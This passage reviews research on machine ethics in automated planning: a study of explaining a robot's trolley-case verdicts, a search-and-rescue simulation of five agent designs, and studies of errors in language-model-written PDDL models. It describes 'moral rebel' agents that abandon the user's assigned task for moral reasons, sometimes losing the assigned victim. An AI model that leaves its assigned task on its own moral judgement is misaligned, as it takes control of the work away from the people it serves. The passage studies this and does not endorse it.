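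People who had read a utilitarian explanation thought it more likely that the robot would approve of the push than people who had read either of the other explanations did. Pulling the lever was permissible in both the utilitarian and deontological explanations, so people weren't simply carrying over the first verdict. Explanations that covered the alternative seemed to help a little, but the difference was not statistically significant.

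The study used one pair of dilemmas and three simple principles. Every participant got an explanation, so the study can't show how well people would have predicted the verdicts without one. It tested whether people could predict the robot's verdicts, which is easier than noticing that the robot's designers gave a fact the wrong value.

### Five agents in a rescue simulation

In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) used a simulated search and rescue to measure how a set of rules affects an agent's work as a whole, which single cases don't show. They call an agent a moral rebel if it departs from its assigned task for moral reasons.

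Each scenario is a grid of 20 by 20 cells with five victims, five hazard zones of 4 by 4 cells and a safe haven. The user assigns the agent one victim. The agent has to reach a victim within 45 time units to save them, and can carry two at once. All five designs start with the same plan for the assigned victim, but they differ in how they may change it along the way:

- The *Amoral* agent never changes the plan.
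- The *Utilitarian* agent makes a detour to a victim within five cells if picking them up raises its utility.
- The *Deontic* agent replaces any step into a hazard zone with a better one where it can, and makes no detours.
- The *Utilitarian-Deontic* agent makes detours but stays out of hazard zones.
- The *Dutiful* agent does the same, but makes at most one detour, and only if it can still save the assigned victim.

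The researchers ran each agent on 1,000 random scenarios under two conditions. In one, entering a hazard cell took six time units instead of one. In the other, it took no extra time but still counted as breaking a rule.

| Agent | Assigned victim saved, slow hazards | Assigned victim saved, hazards no slower | Enters hazard zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 72.6% | 100% | Yes |
| Utilitarian | Lowest of the five | 63.3% | Yes, most often |
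| Deontic | 81.3% | 81.1% | Never |
| Utilitarian-Deontic | Relatively low | 50.7% | Never |
| Dutiful | 81.2% | 81.1% | Never |

With slow hazards, the Dutiful agent also rescued the most people overall. Without the delay, it rescued an average of 1.54 people per scenario, compared with 1.36 for the Utilitarian-Deontic agent. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that keeping a commitment is a separate part of moral behaviour, and that combining utility with prohibitions doesn't provide it.

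The two conditions differ only in how fast the hazards are. The Deontic agent seemed better at its task than the Amoral agent only because the hazards were slow. When they were faster, the Amoral agent saved every assigned victim and the Deontic agent lost almost one in five. Hazard zones cover up to a fifth of the grid, and an agent that never enters them can't collect the victims inside, which probably explains most of those deaths. Entering a hazard zone doesn't hurt anything in the simulation, so the number of broken rules doesn't measure harm.

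The Utilitarian agent's poor results provide little evidence about utilitarianism. The agent compares its present state with the state just after it picks up the extra victim, so it ignores the later death of the assigned victim. A utilitarian who looked further ahead would refuse a detour that caused more deaths than it prevented. Running a few cases with agreed verdicts would have shown that the encoding doesn't represent the theory it is named after.

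### Models that nobody wrote by hand

Every test so far assumes that a person wrote the planning model. People have usually written the model and the goal together, so the goal covered most of what the model recorded. Klassen and colleagues argued in 2022 that this will change when programs learn models from data. Whoever sets the goal may not know which fluents exist or exactly what they stand for, or may expect the planner to fill in the obvious, as a human assistant would. The goal is then more likely to omit something people want.

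A large vocabulary can also help, because a learned model might include a fluent for whether the vase is intact, which someone modelling a delivery would have left out. A planner that limits changes can then protect the vase even though nobody mentioned it, but only if the model also records which actions break it. No measurements were given to support this argument.

Later studies suggest that generated models often get such effects wrong. In *Text2World*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 16 language models to write fluents and actions in PDDL from English descriptions that deliberately didn't spell out preconditions and effects. They checked the work of one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by hand. Of 101 planning domains, 24 were correct, 12 had syntax errors and 65 had semantic errors.

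Of the 91 errors of meaning they classified, 26 were missing or incorrect effects and six were superfluous effects. Superfluous effects may be harmless in ordinary planning, but they can change a moral verdict, as the extra effect of refraining did. When Hu and colleagues asked a language model to detect errors of meaning, it was right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.

These figures are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and results have improved since. On the same benchmark, *Agent2World* (2025) used several cooperating language-model agents and scored 15.3 points higher on a 100-point measure that penalises both missing and extra parts.

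Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* that adding a one-sentence constraint, such as a limit on the height of a stack, to simple block-stacking and navigation tasks often halved the share of correct plans. After the language models had corrected their syntax, most of the remaining errors were semantic. The generated task often had no constraint section or lacked a predicate needed to express the constraint. None of the constraints was moral, but a rule against blocking fire exits would need the same kind of translation.

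Goals seem easier to translate. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), who work for the company Filuta AI, found that six language models each translated more than 92% of video game testers' goals correctly, with the best reaching 96%. However, a goal contains much less to get right than a full list of what every action does.

Whole problem descriptions are harder to judge. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the initial state and goal for actions that people had already defined. A planner could often solve the resulting problem even when it didn't match the reference version. Further runs with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that on Planetarium, an older benchmark,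 over 96% of generated PDDL had correct syntax but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the correct meaning.

Automatic repair works best on faults that stop a robot from doing its job. *UniDomain* (2025) learns planning models from robot demonstrations. Of the models that failed, 39% lacked a critical action and 35% contained an action whose preconditions and effects contradicted each other. UniDomain's repair loop corrected all of these faults. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026), one language model made every necessary repair in a tile-painting domain but only a tenth of those needed in another.

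A harmful effect missing from the model is harder to find, because the robot can still plan and finish its task. None of these studies measured how often generated models omit harmful effects in particular. Until someone does, a person should check whom each generated action could hurt, starting with the actions the planner uses most.

### What a proof can establish

A planner can come with a proof that all its plans satisfy do-no-harm. The proof concerns the plans and the encoding, so it would still hold if the program's definition of "bad" were reversed. Every plan would then avoid causing anything defined as bad, including the survival of five people.

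Designers can test by observation whether the encoding describes the world correctly. If the designers of the hospital robot assume that someone stands behind the fire door 10% of the time, they can check 500 doorways and expect to find about 50 people. If they find 150, their estimate is too low, and they have learned this without the robot hitting anyone.

Neither a proof nor a count of doorways can show that the encoding is morally right. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* points out that in a new domain there is no independent standard for checking a specification's meaning. Cases with agreed verdicts provide a partial standard, but they tend to be easy. Utilitarianism and do-no-harm both permit a plan that reaches the best possible outcome and causes nothing bad, so an encoding of either would pass a test made up only of such plans.

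The test set therefore needs some cases where the principles give different verdicts, such as the two trolley cases, and somebody has to decide which verdict the robot should give. That decision is a moral judgement, and the designers should record who made it and why, so that the patients and staff affected by the robot know whom to ask if they think the decision is wrong.
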